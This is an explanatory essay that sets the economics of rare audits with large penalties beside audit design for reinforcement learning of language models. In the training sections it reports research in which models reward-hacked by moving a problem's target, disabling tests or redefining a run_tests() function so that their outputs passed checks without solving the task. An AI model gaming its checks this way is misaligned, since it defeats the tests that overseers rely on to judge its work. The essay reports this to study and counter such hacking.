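# Rare checks with large penalties, and rare audits with large weights in AI training

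## The two decisions: how often to check and how much each check counts

Random auditing means checking only some cases and giving each failed check a consequence large enough to make up for the unchecked cases. Tax authorities, environmental regulators and ticket inspectors work this way because checking every return, factory or passenger would cost too much. In 2026, several research groups applied the same idea to training language models, where thoroughly checking everything a model writes is also often too expensive.

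In both settings, someone has to choose two numbers. The first is the audit probability, p, which is the chance that a given case gets an audit, meaning an expensive and reliable check. The second is how much a failed audit counts. In law enforcement, this is the penalty, F, which violators lose when an audit catches them. In training, it is the size of the correction that a failed audit feeds back into the model. A low p saves money, and a large consequence may compensate for the rarity of audits.

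### Enforcement: someone who can do the sum

The economics of law enforcement is the older of the two literatures. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) lists four choices a state must make: whether to punish everyone who causes harm or only those who fall below some standard, whether to use fines or prison, how large to make the sanction, and how much to spend on detection, which determines the probability of catching an offender. Only the last two matter here. Much of the framework goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who saw in 1789 that a fine should rise when detection is uncertain. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker formalized the problem and added the probability of detection to the state's choices.

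In this model, a person breaks a rule only when the gain g is greater than the expected penalty p × F, where p is the chance of detection and F is the fine. For example, a firm can either pay $1,000 to haul its waste to a proper site or dump it in a river for free. With a fine of $20,000 and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $2,000, so the firm pays for haulage. If the chance falls to 4%, the expected penalty is $800, so the firm dumps the waste.

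The firm makes this comparison before it acts, so it needs a rough idea of p and F. If it believes the figures, it hauls its waste, and the threat has worked even though no inspector has visited and the firm has paid no fine.

Raising p requires more inspectors, laboratories and court time. Raising F costs almost nothing in the basic model, because a fine only moves money from the violator to the state, though Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that collecting fines has costs in practice. This difference in cost is why economists ask how low p can go, and why, in the simplest version of the theory, the best fine is the highest one possible.

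### Training: what happens in one step

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It adds a token drawn from those probabilities, then repeats the process until the output is complete. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they do, call this way of producing outputs a policy. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) uses the fuller term "stochastic policy", because the same prompt can lead to different outputs on different runs. Training changes the probabilities without anyone reading the rules and weighing them.

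It does so in many small steps of the same form. The model being trained produces outputs, something scores them, and a routine adjusts the model in light of the scores, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lays out the loop. The auditing experiments of 2026 mostly use a method with the name group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. One step of it runs like this:

1. The training program takes a prompt, say a maths problem, and samples a group of outputs from the current policy, commonly eight or sixteen.
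2. A checker gives each output a reward, which is just a number: for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward. Many versions then divide by the spread of rewards in the group.
4. For each output the program computes a gradient. This is the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that this output becomes more probable. The program multiplies each gradient by that output's advantage and adds up the results.
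5. The optimizer, the routine that actually changes the parameters, takes a small step in the resulting direction.

The direction is the sum over outputs of Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), where xᵢ is the prompt, yᵢ is the output, π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the policy gives that output, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Each term pushes its output's probability up if Aᵢ is positive and down if Aᵢ is negative, and it pushes harder when Aᵢ is larger in absolute value.

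How strongly an update pushes an output depends on the rewards of the other attempts in its group as well as its own. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), four attempts at one question get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so before any division the two right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and are reinforced, while the two wrong ones have an advantage of −0.5 and are suppressed. If only one of the four had been right, the average would have been 0.25, and that answer would have been reinforced more strongly for the same reward, with an advantage of +0.75. If all four had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing to the update.

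### Cheap checks and the outputs that game them

All of this relies on the checker in step 2. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the checker is an automatic test that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against test cases. It has to use little compute because it runs on every output. The runs in *Steering RL Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had 256 outputs per step for 200 steps, or more than 50,000 outputs for one small experiment.

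A quick check can accept something it should reject. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a training task where this is easy to see. The model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. It works with two files, one that holds the problem and a blank for the answer, and one that holds the test. Suppose the numbers are 2, 7 and 10 and the target is 34. An honest solution is (10 + 7) × 2. But the model can edit both files, so it can also write 2 + 7 + 10 and change the target to 19, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The output then passes the quick check without solving the original problem. An output that passes the quick check but would fail an audit is a hack. The audit here is a calculation against the original numbers and target.

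Models learned both tricks in training. Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and two of them learned to hack. One of the two, a model with 3 billion parameters, ended up hacking about 60% of the time, always by moving the target. A larger model from the same family resisted at first. After a preliminary round of training on worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained hacks, followed by reinforcement learning, it hacked in 96% of cases, nearly always by disabling the test. Llama 3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after the same preliminary round.

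*Steering RL Training* describes a similar gap in a set of programming problems. The grader called a function named run_tests(), which a solution could replace by defining its own function with that name. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After training, it hacked in about 79% of them, and in another 14% it gave a correct answer but overwrote the tests anyway. The same model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, so the behaviour came from the updates.

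A hack and a correct answer both receive the reward for passing, so within one group they get the same advantage and the update makes both more likely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show formally that training maximises the total probability of passing the check, regardless of how that total splits between correct answers and hacks. They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a check that covered only the last two digits and a hint in each prompt that made copying easy. At the end of training, 99.4% of outputs on test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

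More data from the same check would not have helped. Moya and colleagues compare two possible worlds, one in which every passing output is correct and one in which some are hacks. The check returns identical verdicts in each, so the training records look alike, and any alarm based on them goes off equally often in both worlds. Someone who opens the files in *Countdown-Code* can see that the target has changed, but reading them is an extra check. The information has to come from outside the original check, and audits are one way to get it.

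Audits can take a lot of computing. For software, the natural audit is to run all of a project's tests, which *PerfAgent* (2026), a paper on automatic code optimisation, calls "prohibitively expensive" on large real-world repositories. Running only the tests that a change could affect cut the number of tests by 47% to 99%, depending on the project and the benchmark. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem and audits about a third of the passing outputs in one environment and 28% in another. Li, Wang and colleagues limited the audits by choice, since in both environments they could run the audit on every output, which let them measure hacking exactly. Their results are evidence about how to use a limited number of audits, but do not cover the harder case in which the audit itself is slow or unreliable.

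Audits take place after the training program computes rewards and before it computes advantages. The program audits some of the outputs that passed the routine check. When an audit finds a hack, the program lowers that output's reward, and the rest of the step proceeds as before. Moya and colleagues instead leave the rewards unchanged and add a correction to the update that steers the policy away from hacks that audits have found. In their digit task, auditing every passing output brought correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them brought it to 95.2%. That is encouraging for low audit rates, though the model had only half a billion parameters and the task was artificial.

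### Deterring a person and updating a policy

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, carry Becker's model over to AI training directly. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, sometimes sends an answer for closer examination. The solver receives a reward r_A if an audit finds the answer sound or if no audit takes place, and a lower reward r_M if an audit finds it unsound. There is also a pull towards unsound answers, Ω, because ordinary training tends to favour answers that merely sound convincing. In this model, the signal favours sound answers when

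p × (r_A − r_M) > Ω.

This is the same comparison the waste firm makes, except that the difference between the two rewards replaces the fine and Ω replaces the money saved by dumping.

The resemblance is in the arithmetic, and it is easy to read too much into it. Agarwal and colleagues say that an agent is "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour, which they contrast with a model consciously reasoning about rewards. Applied to a model, "incentive" has only that meaning here. Some models may also reason about how people train them, but the training step doesn't require it.

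If the environmental agency doubles its fine, the firm can change its plans the next morning, and a large penalty can keep it honest for years without ever being imposed. A policy changes only gradually, through updates on actual outputs and their scores, so a penalty that no audit triggers has no effect on it. Meanwhile, every undetected hack collects the full reward for passing and becomes a little more likely. The firm also keeps its gain when nobody catches it, but it has already weighed that gain against the risk. The policy doesn't make this calculation, so the updates themselves have to balance the rewards for undetected hacks against the penalties for detected ones, over many outputs and many steps.

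### The same product at a tenth of the price

The average consequence is the chance of an audit times the size of the consequence, so anyone who wants to audit less often can keep the average the same by making the consequence larger. The table continues the waste example and adds a training case, where the aim is to lower a hack's reward by 1 on average.

| Audit probability | Fine | Expected penalty | Reward change for a hack that an audit catches | Average reward change per hack |
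|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 | −10 | −1 |
| 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 | −100 | −1 |
| 0.1% | $2,000,000 | $2,000 | −1,000 | −1 |

Each entry in the training column is the change you want divided by the audit probability, p. From one line to the next, p falls tenfold and the size rises tenfold, so a tenth as many audits are needed and both averages stay the same. Is anything lost by auditing less often in this way?

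If the expected penalty is the same, the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer frequent checks with small penalties over rare checks with large ones. But a firm with $50,000 in the bank cannot pay a $200,000 fine, and people may not treat a small chance of ruin as equal to a moderate chance of a moderate fine. In training, most steps at the lowest audit rate would contain no caught hacks, and a few would contain a very large correction, which then has to pass through the division in step 3 and the optimizer before it changes the model.

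## Setting the inspection rate and the fine for people who weigh only expected cost

The case for rare checks and large fines is simplest for people who care only about averages, whom economists call risk neutral. To them, a certain loss of £100 is exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing £1,000, so they decide whether to comply by comparing the gain from breaking the rule with the expected fine, p × F. If the two are equal, Polinsky and Shavell assume that the person complies. This is only for convenience, because one more pound on the fine would make complying the better choice.

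### Three policies for one town

Suppose each of the 1,000 people in a town could gain £100 by breaking a rule. An inspection costs £50 and always uncovers a violation, and the town picks the people to inspect at random. An expected fine of £100 is then enough to make everyone comply, and the town can produce it in many ways:

| Inspection probability | Inspections | Fine | Expected fine | Cost of inspections |
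|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | £200 | £100 | £25,000 |
| 0.05 | 50 | £2,000 | £100 | £2,500 |
| 0.005 | 5 | £20,000 | £100 | £250 |

Everyone complies under each policy, so nobody pays a fine, and the policies differ only in how much the town spends on inspections. The town spends a hundredth as much under the policy with the largest fine as under the policy with the smallest.

Real inspections can be expensive too. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, reports that in fiscal 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission spent $1,272,000 plus overhead to inspect 12,625 plants for truthful labelling of furs and textiles and settle 213 cases. That is about $100 a plant, or $6,000 for each case settled.

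The three policies collect the same average amount in fines even when some people violate. Suppose 20 of the residents could gain £150 instead of £100, so they violate under all three policies. With an inspection probability of 0.5, inspectors catch ten of them on average and collect £2,000. With 0.05, they catch one on average and again collect £2,000. With 0.005, they catch an average of one person every ten rounds of inspections and collect £20,000, which is still £2,000 a round.

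### Becker's argument and Stigler's

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, wrote society's total loss from offences as a sum of three parts:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × F × O.

O is the number of offences. D is the damage they do minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with p. The last term is society's loss from punishment. It multiplies the number of offenders punished, p × O, by F, the loss each one suffers, and by b, which converts the offenders' loss into society's. For a fine, b is about zero. For prison, b is greater than one because the prisoner suffers and everyone else pays for the guards and buildings.

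If people are risk neutral, the number of offences depends only on p × F. Halving p and doubling F keeps this product the same, so offences, damage and the cost of punishment don't change, but C falls. The state can then repeat the step. Becker concluded that the loss is smallest when p is "arbitrarily close to zero" and F is high enough to hold offences at the number society wants.

The argument works for any value of b, so it covers prison as well as fines. Doubling the sentence and convicting half as many people leaves the total years served the same and spends less on police and courts. Polinsky and Shavell prove this for people who find each additional year in prison as bad as the one before.

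Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, quote the economist Kolm's summary of the extreme version as "hang offenders with probability zero". Becker thought that real governments had also been drawn to rare, severe punishment. English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught rather few criminals and punished those they convicted severely. He reasoned that taxpayers can see what more police and judges cost, while a harsher sentence that keeps the expected punishment the same has no obvious cost to offset the saving.

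Stigler's essay, first published in 1970, starts from the enforcement budget. With enough policemen, a state could identify almost every speeding car, but no society would pay for that. The state can often increase punishments, however, without using more resources. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction makes an expected punishment of $100. A larger fine raises the expected punishment, and seizing everything an offender owns may cost little more than collecting a moderate sum. Stigler set out this argument for extreme penalties in order to counter it, pointing out that criminals who already face the worst penalty for small crimes have no reason to avoid larger ones.

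### A short proof

Becker did not put an upper limit on the fine. In 1979, Carr-Hill and Stern, and separately Polinsky and Shavell, pointed out that if the fine has a limit, his argument implies setting it at that limit. This is the maximal-fine result, and its proof is short.

Let w be the penalty ceiling, which Polinsky and Shavell take to be everything a person owns. Let e be the state's spending on enforcement, so that the probability of detection p(e) rises with e. People differ in how much they would gain from a violation, and z(g) is the density of people with gain g. Each violation does harm h. Social welfare is then

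W = ∫ (g − h) z(g) dg − e,

where the integral runs from g = p(e) × F upwards. In words, it adds up gain minus harm for everyone whose gain exceeds the expected fine, and then subtracts the cost of enforcement. The fine itself is not a term in the sum, because it only changes hands.

1. Suppose that the best policy had a fine F below w, with some positive spending e.
2. Raise the fine to w and cut spending until the new probability p′ satisfies p′ × w = p(e) × F.
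3. The expected fine has not changed, so the same people violate as before and the integral has the same value.
4. Spending is lower, so W is higher. The original policy was therefore not the best one.

The proof does not determine how many violations to allow. Under these assumptions, people who disagree about that should still agree to set the fine as high as possible.

The maximal-fine result doesn't depend on counting offenders' gains as benefits. Stigler doubted that society puts any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gets out of the crime, but replacing (g − h) with −h in the integral doesn't affect step 3. Polinsky and Shavell accept that leaving the gains out would call for more deterrence.

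### What the expected fine should equal

Sometimes an enforcer can't choose p. A regulator may have a fixed number of inspectors and control only the fine. In that case the best fine for risk-neutral people is

F = h / p,

the harm divided by the probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, use a harm of $1,000 and a 25% chance of detection, which gives a fine of $4,000 and an expected fine of $1,000. Bentham already had essentially this formula.

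The fine stops at h / p because some violations are worth more than the harm they do. Suppose the waste firm's dumping would do only $600 of damage, so that paying $1,000 for haulage would waste $400. With a 10% chance of detection, the rule sets a fine of $6,000, so the expected fine is $600 and the firm dumps. A fine of $20,000 would make it pay for haulage anyway. If dumping did $5,000 of damage, the rule would set a fine of $50,000 and the firm would haul.

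The rule matters less when the law punishes only people who fall below some standard. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, a precaution costing $700 would prevent $1,000 of harm, and only people who skip it are liable. At a 25% chance of detection, any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution cheaper than the expected fine. If the authorities never make a mistake, even a $40,000 fine would do no additional damage, because anyone can avoid it by taking the precaution.

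### Why the best policy lets some violations through

If the state controls both numbers, it sets the fine at w and then only has to choose p. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best p is lower than the rule above would give, so the expected fine is less than the harm.

In this version of the town example, the 1,000 residents' gains from a violation range evenly from £0 to £200, each violation does £100 of harm, and the largest possible fine is £1,000. Inspections still cost £50. With the largest fine, a 10% chance of inspection makes the expected fine £100, equal to the harm, so only people who gain more than £100 violate. The table shows what happens when the town inspects less.

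| Inspection probability | Expected fine | Cost of inspections | Harm minus gain for the additional violators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £100 | £5,000 | £0 | £5,000 |
| 9% | £90 | £4,500 | £250 | £4,750 |
| 8% | £80 | £4,000 | £1,000 | £5,000 |
| 7% | £70 | £3,500 | £2,250 | £5,750 |

Cutting the inspection rate from 10% to 9% saves £500 but leads 50 more people to break the rule. Each of them does £100 of harm and gains between £90 and £100, so the net loss averages £5 a person, or £250 in total. Cutting the rate from 9% to 8% saves another £500, but the next 50 violators gain only £80 to £90 each, and the net loss from them is £750, so the town does best at 9%.

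In general, the best level of spending satisfies

(h − p(e) × w) × dZ/de = 1,

where Z is the share of people whose gain is below the expected fine, with the population counted as one. The left side is the value of one more pound of enforcement: the number of additional people it deters, times the net loss that each of them would have caused. The right side is the pound. Because the right side is positive, h must be greater than p × w, so the expected fine falls short of the harm.

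How far the best expected fine falls short depends on the maximum fine. If the town could fine people £10,000, the best expected fine would be £99, with about ten inspections. When fines are large, the town needs so few inspections to deter people that it would save little by deterring them less.

All of this assumes that gains vary smoothly from person to person. In the original town, everyone gains exactly £100. If the town cut its inspections from five to four and kept the fine at £20,000, the expected fine would drop to £80 and all 1,000 residents would violate.

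### Fixed and variable enforcement costs

So far the only enforcement cost has been the cost of inspections, but agencies also pay to investigate, prosecute and collect fines. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, distinguish fixed costs, such as testing the water in a lake, which do not depend on how many people violate, from variable costs, such as prosecuting polluters, which rise with the number of violators. The town's £50 inspections are a fixed cost in this sense, because the town pays for them whether or not anyone breaks the rule.

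If collecting each fine costs k, the best fine becomes

F = h / p + k.

Suppose a polluter does $10,000 of harm, the chance of detection is 50%, and imposing the fine costs $3,000. The fine should be $10,000 / 0.5 + $3,000 = $23,000. The expected fine is then $11,500, which covers the $10,000 of harm and the $1,500 the state expects to spend on imposing the fine.

The formula leaves out the cost of testing the lake because one more polluter doesn't make testing more expensive. The cost still affects the fine, because a state that finds testing expensive will test less, which lowers p and raises h / p.

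Polinsky and Shavell show that the fine should include each enforcement cost divided by the probability, at the moment the cost arises, that the violator will end up paying. This probability is lower at earlier stages, because an agency may investigate and prosecute a suspect and still fail to impose a fine. If a third of prosecutions lead to a fine, each prosecution costs $1,000, and collection costs $500, the agency should add $1,000 × 3 + $500 = $3,500 to the fine. The collection cost isn't multiplied because by then the violator is certain to pay.

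Stigler had proposed a cruder fine for firms that mislabel textiles, equal to the year's harm plus the enforcement agency's costs, all multiplied by 1/p. By the later reasoning, this fine is too high. It includes fixed costs that violators did not cause, and it multiplies the cost of prosecution by 1/p even though that cost arises only after a violator is caught.

The formula can give a fine below the maximum, unlike the maximal-fine result, because in the 1990 model one level of detection effort covers people who do different amounts of harm, as when the same water tests pick up large and small spills. The state can't test less often for small spills alone, so it sets a smaller fine for them. The formula applies until the fine reaches the ceiling. With a 50% chance of detection, a $3,000 collection cost and violators who own $100,000, the fine reaches the ceiling at a harm of $48,500, and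 anyone who does more harm pays the maximum and is underdeterred. If every violation did the same harm, Polinsky and Shavell note, the best fine would again be everything the violator owns, whatever enforcement costs.

Variable costs also affect how often to check, and if they are high enough, the best policy is not to enforce the rule at all. Even if detection were free, the state might not want to catch everyone, because it would then have to prosecute them all.

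These costs are often a sizeable fraction of the money at stake. In the mid-1980s, the US Internal Revenue Service spent 20 to 35 cents on audits of most categories of taxpayer for every additional dollar the audits brought in. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that processing a $10 parking ticket takes about six minutes of paid work, which costs about $2.

### How actual enforcement compares

In practice, inspections are often rare but fines are not large. Polinsky and Shavell report that the Internal Revenue Service audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995 and that the usual civil penalty was 20% of the unpaid tax. Someone who underpaid by a dollar would owe $1.20 if audited, so the expected payment would be about 2 cents. For the expected payment to equal the unpaid dollar, the amount due after an audit would have to be about $59.

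They conclude from figures like these that the authorities could double many fines, cut enforcement spending and deter just as many people. They also think current deterrence is too weak in many areas. For instance, the expected fine for drunk driving was about a quarter of the expected harm.

The 2-cent tax estimate is fair only for income that nobody else reports, because the Internal Revenue Service also compares returns with what payers report. Someone whose income appears in those reports is much more likely to be caught than the audit rate suggests. In fiscal 1981, this screening brought in $530 million and cost $54 million.

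### The assumptions

The argument for the highest fine and the lowest probability assumes that:

- people are risk neutral;
- the penalty ceiling is high enough for the fine that a low probability requires;
- inspectors never punish anyone who complied;
- people know the probability of an inspection, at least roughly;
- fines cost nothing to collect;
- officials, judges and juries impose the fine that the law provides for.

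Economists have written most about risk aversion, wrongful punishment and limits on what people can pay, any of which can make a moderate fine better than the highest one.

Residents can estimate a high inspection rate more easily than a low one. At a probability of 0.5, the town inspects half the residents every round, and everybody can see roughly how likely an inspection is. At 0.005 it inspects five people out of 1,000, and a resident could go years without meeting anyone who has been inspected. If residents guess that the probability is half its true value, they put the expected cost of the £20,000 fine at £50 and violate. The town could publish the probability, but residents would have to believe it.

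People may also know the probability and still give it the wrong weight. Dhami and al-Nowaihi found that Becker's conclusion holds under two theories of choice that allow for this. In rank-dependent utility, people treat small probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Cumulative prospect theory adds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The result doesn't help where violators have little money, because it allows fines of any size.

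Collection costs weaken the argument for rare checks and large fines only when they rise faster than the fine, for instance because people facing a very large fine hide their assets and fight the case for years. A fixed cost for each fine strengthens the argument, because a lower probability means fewer fines to collect. A cost proportional to the fine leaves it intact, for the same reason that the argument works for prison.

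Large fines can also reduce the chance of detection, since violators have more reason to hide what they did. And they let inspectors demand larger bribes. A resident facing a £200 fine won't pay an inspector more than £200 to ignore the violation, but one facing £20,000 might offer far more.

The remaining question is whether officials will impose the fine. Becker noted that judges or juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high, so raising the fine can make convictions harder to get. Stigler saw the same reluctance in juries, and in legislatures that cut an agency's budget when they don't take an offence seriously. Suppose officials in the town think £20,000 absurd for a £100 gain and waive half of the fines. The expected fine falls to £50, so the town needs ten inspections instead of five. These cost £500, still far less than £25,000. But if doubling the fine always halved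 the chance that officials would impose it, the expected fine would stay the same, and the town would gain nothing from a larger fine.

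## Finding how large the penalty can be

With a fine of £20,000, the town in the earlier example needed only five inspections. But if each resident owns £2,000, the town can collect only £2,000 from a violator, and residents who know this will compare their gain with p × £2,000. Let F_max be the penalty ceiling, the most that a violator can lose. A person who would gain g from a violation complies only if p × F_max is at least g, so

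p ≥ g / F_max.

A maximum penalty therefore sets a minimum inspection rate. If the gain is £100 and residents own £2,000, the inspection probability must be at least 0.05. If they own £400, it must be at least 0.25, and the town has to spend £12,500 on inspections instead of £2,500. If they own £100, the town has to inspect everyone. If they own less than that, even inspecting everyone isn't enough, because someone who owns £50 still comes out £50 ahead.

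The maximal-fine result holds for any ceiling on the penalty, but a low ceiling leaves less room to reduce the number of checks. Many AI training routines also cap the size of an update (called clipping), which limits how much effect a rare audit can have.

### People with different amounts to lose

Suppose 500 residents own £400 each, the other 500 own £2,000 each, and everyone would gain £100 from a violation. Only the richer half complies at an inspection rate of 0.05, while everyone complies at 0.25. The additional 200 inspections cost £10,000 and prevent 500 violations, so they are worth it only if each violation does at least £20 more harm than the violator gains.

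In *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1984) solve the problem for two wealth groups whose members differ in how much they would gain from a violation. They assume that the state inspects both groups at the same rate, because adjusting a fine to someone's wealth is easier than designing a detection system that tells rich from poor. Under the best policy, the fine takes everything poorer violators own and still deters them too little. Richer violators pay a higher fine, but it need not take everything they own.

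The version of the town in which gains range evenly from £0 to £200 and each violation does £100 of harm shows why. With the two wealth groups above, the best inspection rate is 0.125. Poorer violators lose all £400 they have, so their expected fine is only £50. Richer violators pay £800, so their expected fine is £100, equal to the harm. Fining the richer group only £400 would deter them too little, and the town can raise their fine at no cost. Fining them £2,000 would raise the expected fine to £250 and deter even people whose gain is greater than the harm.

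Prison makes a larger penalty possible for people with little money. If a resident owns £400 and considers a month in prison as bad as losing £1,600, a £400 fine plus the month amounts to a £2,000 penalty. Polinsky and Shavell show that the state should fine people as much as they can pay before adding any prison time. Otherwise, it could raise the fine and shorten the sentence while keeping the expected penalty the same. The same people would break the rule, but the state would spend less on prisons.

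### When a higher ceiling calls for more inspections

Richer populations do not always need fewer inspections, even though the floor g / F_max falls as the ceiling rises. *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Garoupa, 2000) shows that the exception occurs when the largest possible fine is very small. If the state could fine people no more than a penny, it would spend hardly anything on catching them, because catching them would deter almost nobody. As the ceiling rises from there, inspections become worth paying for.

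The table gives the best inspection rate for the town with gains between £0 and £200, if everyone has the same wealth.

| Largest possible fine | Best inspection rate | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0% | £0 |
| £125 | 16% | £20 |
| £200 | 25% | £50 |
| £400 | 18.75% | £75 |
| £1,000 | 9% | £90 |
| £10,000 | about 1% | £99 |

With a £100 ceiling on the fine, raising the inspection rate by one percentage point costs £500 and raises the expected fine by £1. This deters five people, each of whom would have done about £100 of net harm, so the town only breaks even on the first inspections and has no reason to start inspecting.

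With a higher ceiling, each inspection adds more to the expected fine, which makes inspecting more worthwhile. But the expected fine is also closer to the harm, so the next person the town could deter would do less net harm. In this town the first effect is stronger until the expected fine reaches half the harm, which happens at a ceiling of £200.

Garoupa's general condition depends on how quickly the number of potential violators thins out as the gain rises. Let z(g) again be the density of people with gain g, and let ε = −z′(g) × g / z(g), measured at the expected fine. If ε is less than 1, the best inspection rate rises with the ceiling as long as the expected fine is less than

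h × (1 − ε) / (2 − ε).

When gains are spread evenly, ε is zero and this is h / 2. If ε is 1 or more, the best rate always falls as the ceiling rises. The expected fine rises with the ceiling in every case.

Garoupa also assumes that the authorities know how much people own before choosing whom to inspect. In the town with two wealth groups, they would then inspect the poorer group at 18.75% and the richer group at 4.75%. The cost of inspections plus the net harm from violations would be about £6,700, compared with about £9,400 at a single rate of 12.5%. By the same logic, the town would not inspect anyone who owns £100 or less, so its poorest residents would be free to break the rule.

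### When dismissal is the worst penalty

Limited liability means that there is a fixed limit on what a person can lose. For employees, that limit is usually dismissal, because an employer usually cannot take their house for slacking or stealing. How much dismissal costs them depends on what they could earn elsewhere. If they can get the same wage the next day, dismissal costs them nothing, and no amount of checking will deter them.

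Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, set this out in a simple model. A worker earns a wage w and could earn r elsewhere. The worker may also post a bond b, a deposit that the firm returns unless it catches them shirking. Shirking is worth g to the worker, and the firm detects it with probability p. A worker whom the firm catches loses the wage and the bond but earns r in another job. The worker does the job properly if

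w + b ≥ g + (1 − p)(w + b) + p × r.

The left side is what an honest worker ends up with, and the right side is the average for a shirker. Rearranging gives

w − r ≥ g / p − b.

The wage premium, w − r, is how much more the job pays than the alternative. Without a bond, the premium has to be at least g / p, the same formula as for the town's fine.

A premium costs the firm far more than a fine costs the town, because the firm pays it to every worker who behaves. The table uses the town's numbers, a £100 gain and a £50 check, and assumes that the firm can't ask for a bond.

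| Chance of a check | Wage premium | Cost of checks per worker | Total per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £50 | £150 |
| 0.5 | £200 | £25 | £225 |
| 0.25 | £400 | £12.50 | £412.50 |
| 0.05 | £2,000 | £2.50 | £2,002.50 |

The town saves money by checking less, but this firm does best by checking everyone. If each check cost £400 instead, the best rate would be 0.5, with £200 spent on the premium and £200 on checks. These figures cover a single period. A worker who expects to stay for years also risks losing later premiums, so each premium can be smaller. Economists use the term "efficiency wages" for wages that employers set above the going rate for reasons like this.

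Bonds would make rare checks workable again. Suppose a worker posts £2,000, which the firm returns at the end unless it catches him shirking. With a 5% chance of detection, he has no reason to shirk, even if the job pays no more than he could earn elsewhere. Dickens and colleagues show that if bonds could be any size, a firm should spend nothing on monitoring. Ordinary management would catch some shirkers anyway, and if it caught one in a hundred, a bond of £10,000 would be enough.

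### Why firms check so much

Real firms monitor their workers much more than a policy of rare checks and severe penalties would require. Dickens and colleagues report that about 7% of US private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and that American businesses spent about $12 billion a year on security. Bank of America had 20 people and spent about $1 million a year monitoring the 3,500 employees of its credit card division. Firms also checked every expense claim to some degree, when they could have checked a few and punished cheats severely. Supervisors also organise work, so the 7% overstates the amount of monitoring, but that doesn't easily explain the checks on every expense claim.

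All this checking did not stop theft, which cost employers between $15 billion and $56 billion a year. Dickens and colleagues call the combination a puzzle and look for reasons why firms might not be able to use large bonds.

If the reason were that workers don't have the money, firms would take whatever new employees could afford, or pay them nothing for the first weeks, and few do.

Another possibility is that workers don't trust the firm, which could keep a bond by falsely accusing someone of shirking. Sending forfeited bonds to a charity doesn't solve this, because the firm could still use the threat of forfeiture to demand longer hours or lower pay. But large firms with good reputations pay higher wages than small firms. If distrust were the main obstacle, they could ask for bigger bonds and pay lower wages instead.

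The law also limits the penalty. American and English courts won't enforce a contract term that makes someone pay far more than the harm they caused, but a firm that rarely detects shirking needs such a term to deter it. A firm that loses £100 to a shirker and catches one in twenty would need a £2,000 bond. The rule doesn't apply to dismissal, which courts see as an ordinary business decision. Yet there were few court cases about penalty terms in employment contracts, which suggests that firms were not pushing against the legal limit.

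Dickens and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the most important obstacle to large penalties is how people react to harsh punishment. Managers may be reluctant to impose a penalty that seems out of proportion. Honest employees may take a demand for a large bond as a sign of distrust and work less hard. If they are right, an employer can only set penalties as large as its staff would accept, which can be far less than they could pay.

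### Reasons to stay below the ceiling

An enforcer who can impose a very large penalty may still have reasons not to. Stigler, for example, objected to equal maximum penalties because a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to stop at the smaller offence marginal deterrence.

Suppose the town can fine people up to £10,000 and catches 5% of violators. Someone could gain £550 from a small offence or £600 from a much more harmful one. If both carry the maximum fine, the expected fine is £500 either way, and this person does better with the more harmful offence. If the town cuts the fine for the small offence to £8,000, its expected fine falls to £400 and the person does better with the small offence. But the lower fine no longer deters people who would gain between £400 and £500 from the small offence.

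In general, people who are going to offend anyway choose the lesser offence only if

p × (F_large − F_small) > g_large − g_small.

The gap between the two fines has to be larger than the difference in gains divided by p, which in the example is £50 / 0.05 = £1,000. If the town caught only 0.5% of violators, the gap would have to be more than £10,000, which the ceiling doesn't allow. Rare checks therefore make it harder to grade penalties by the seriousness of the offence. The state can instead vary the probability of catching offenders, and Stigler expected it to pursue those who commit larger crimes more tenaciously. Detectives can do this because they choose which cases to pursue, but a random inspection is equally likely to uncover either offence.

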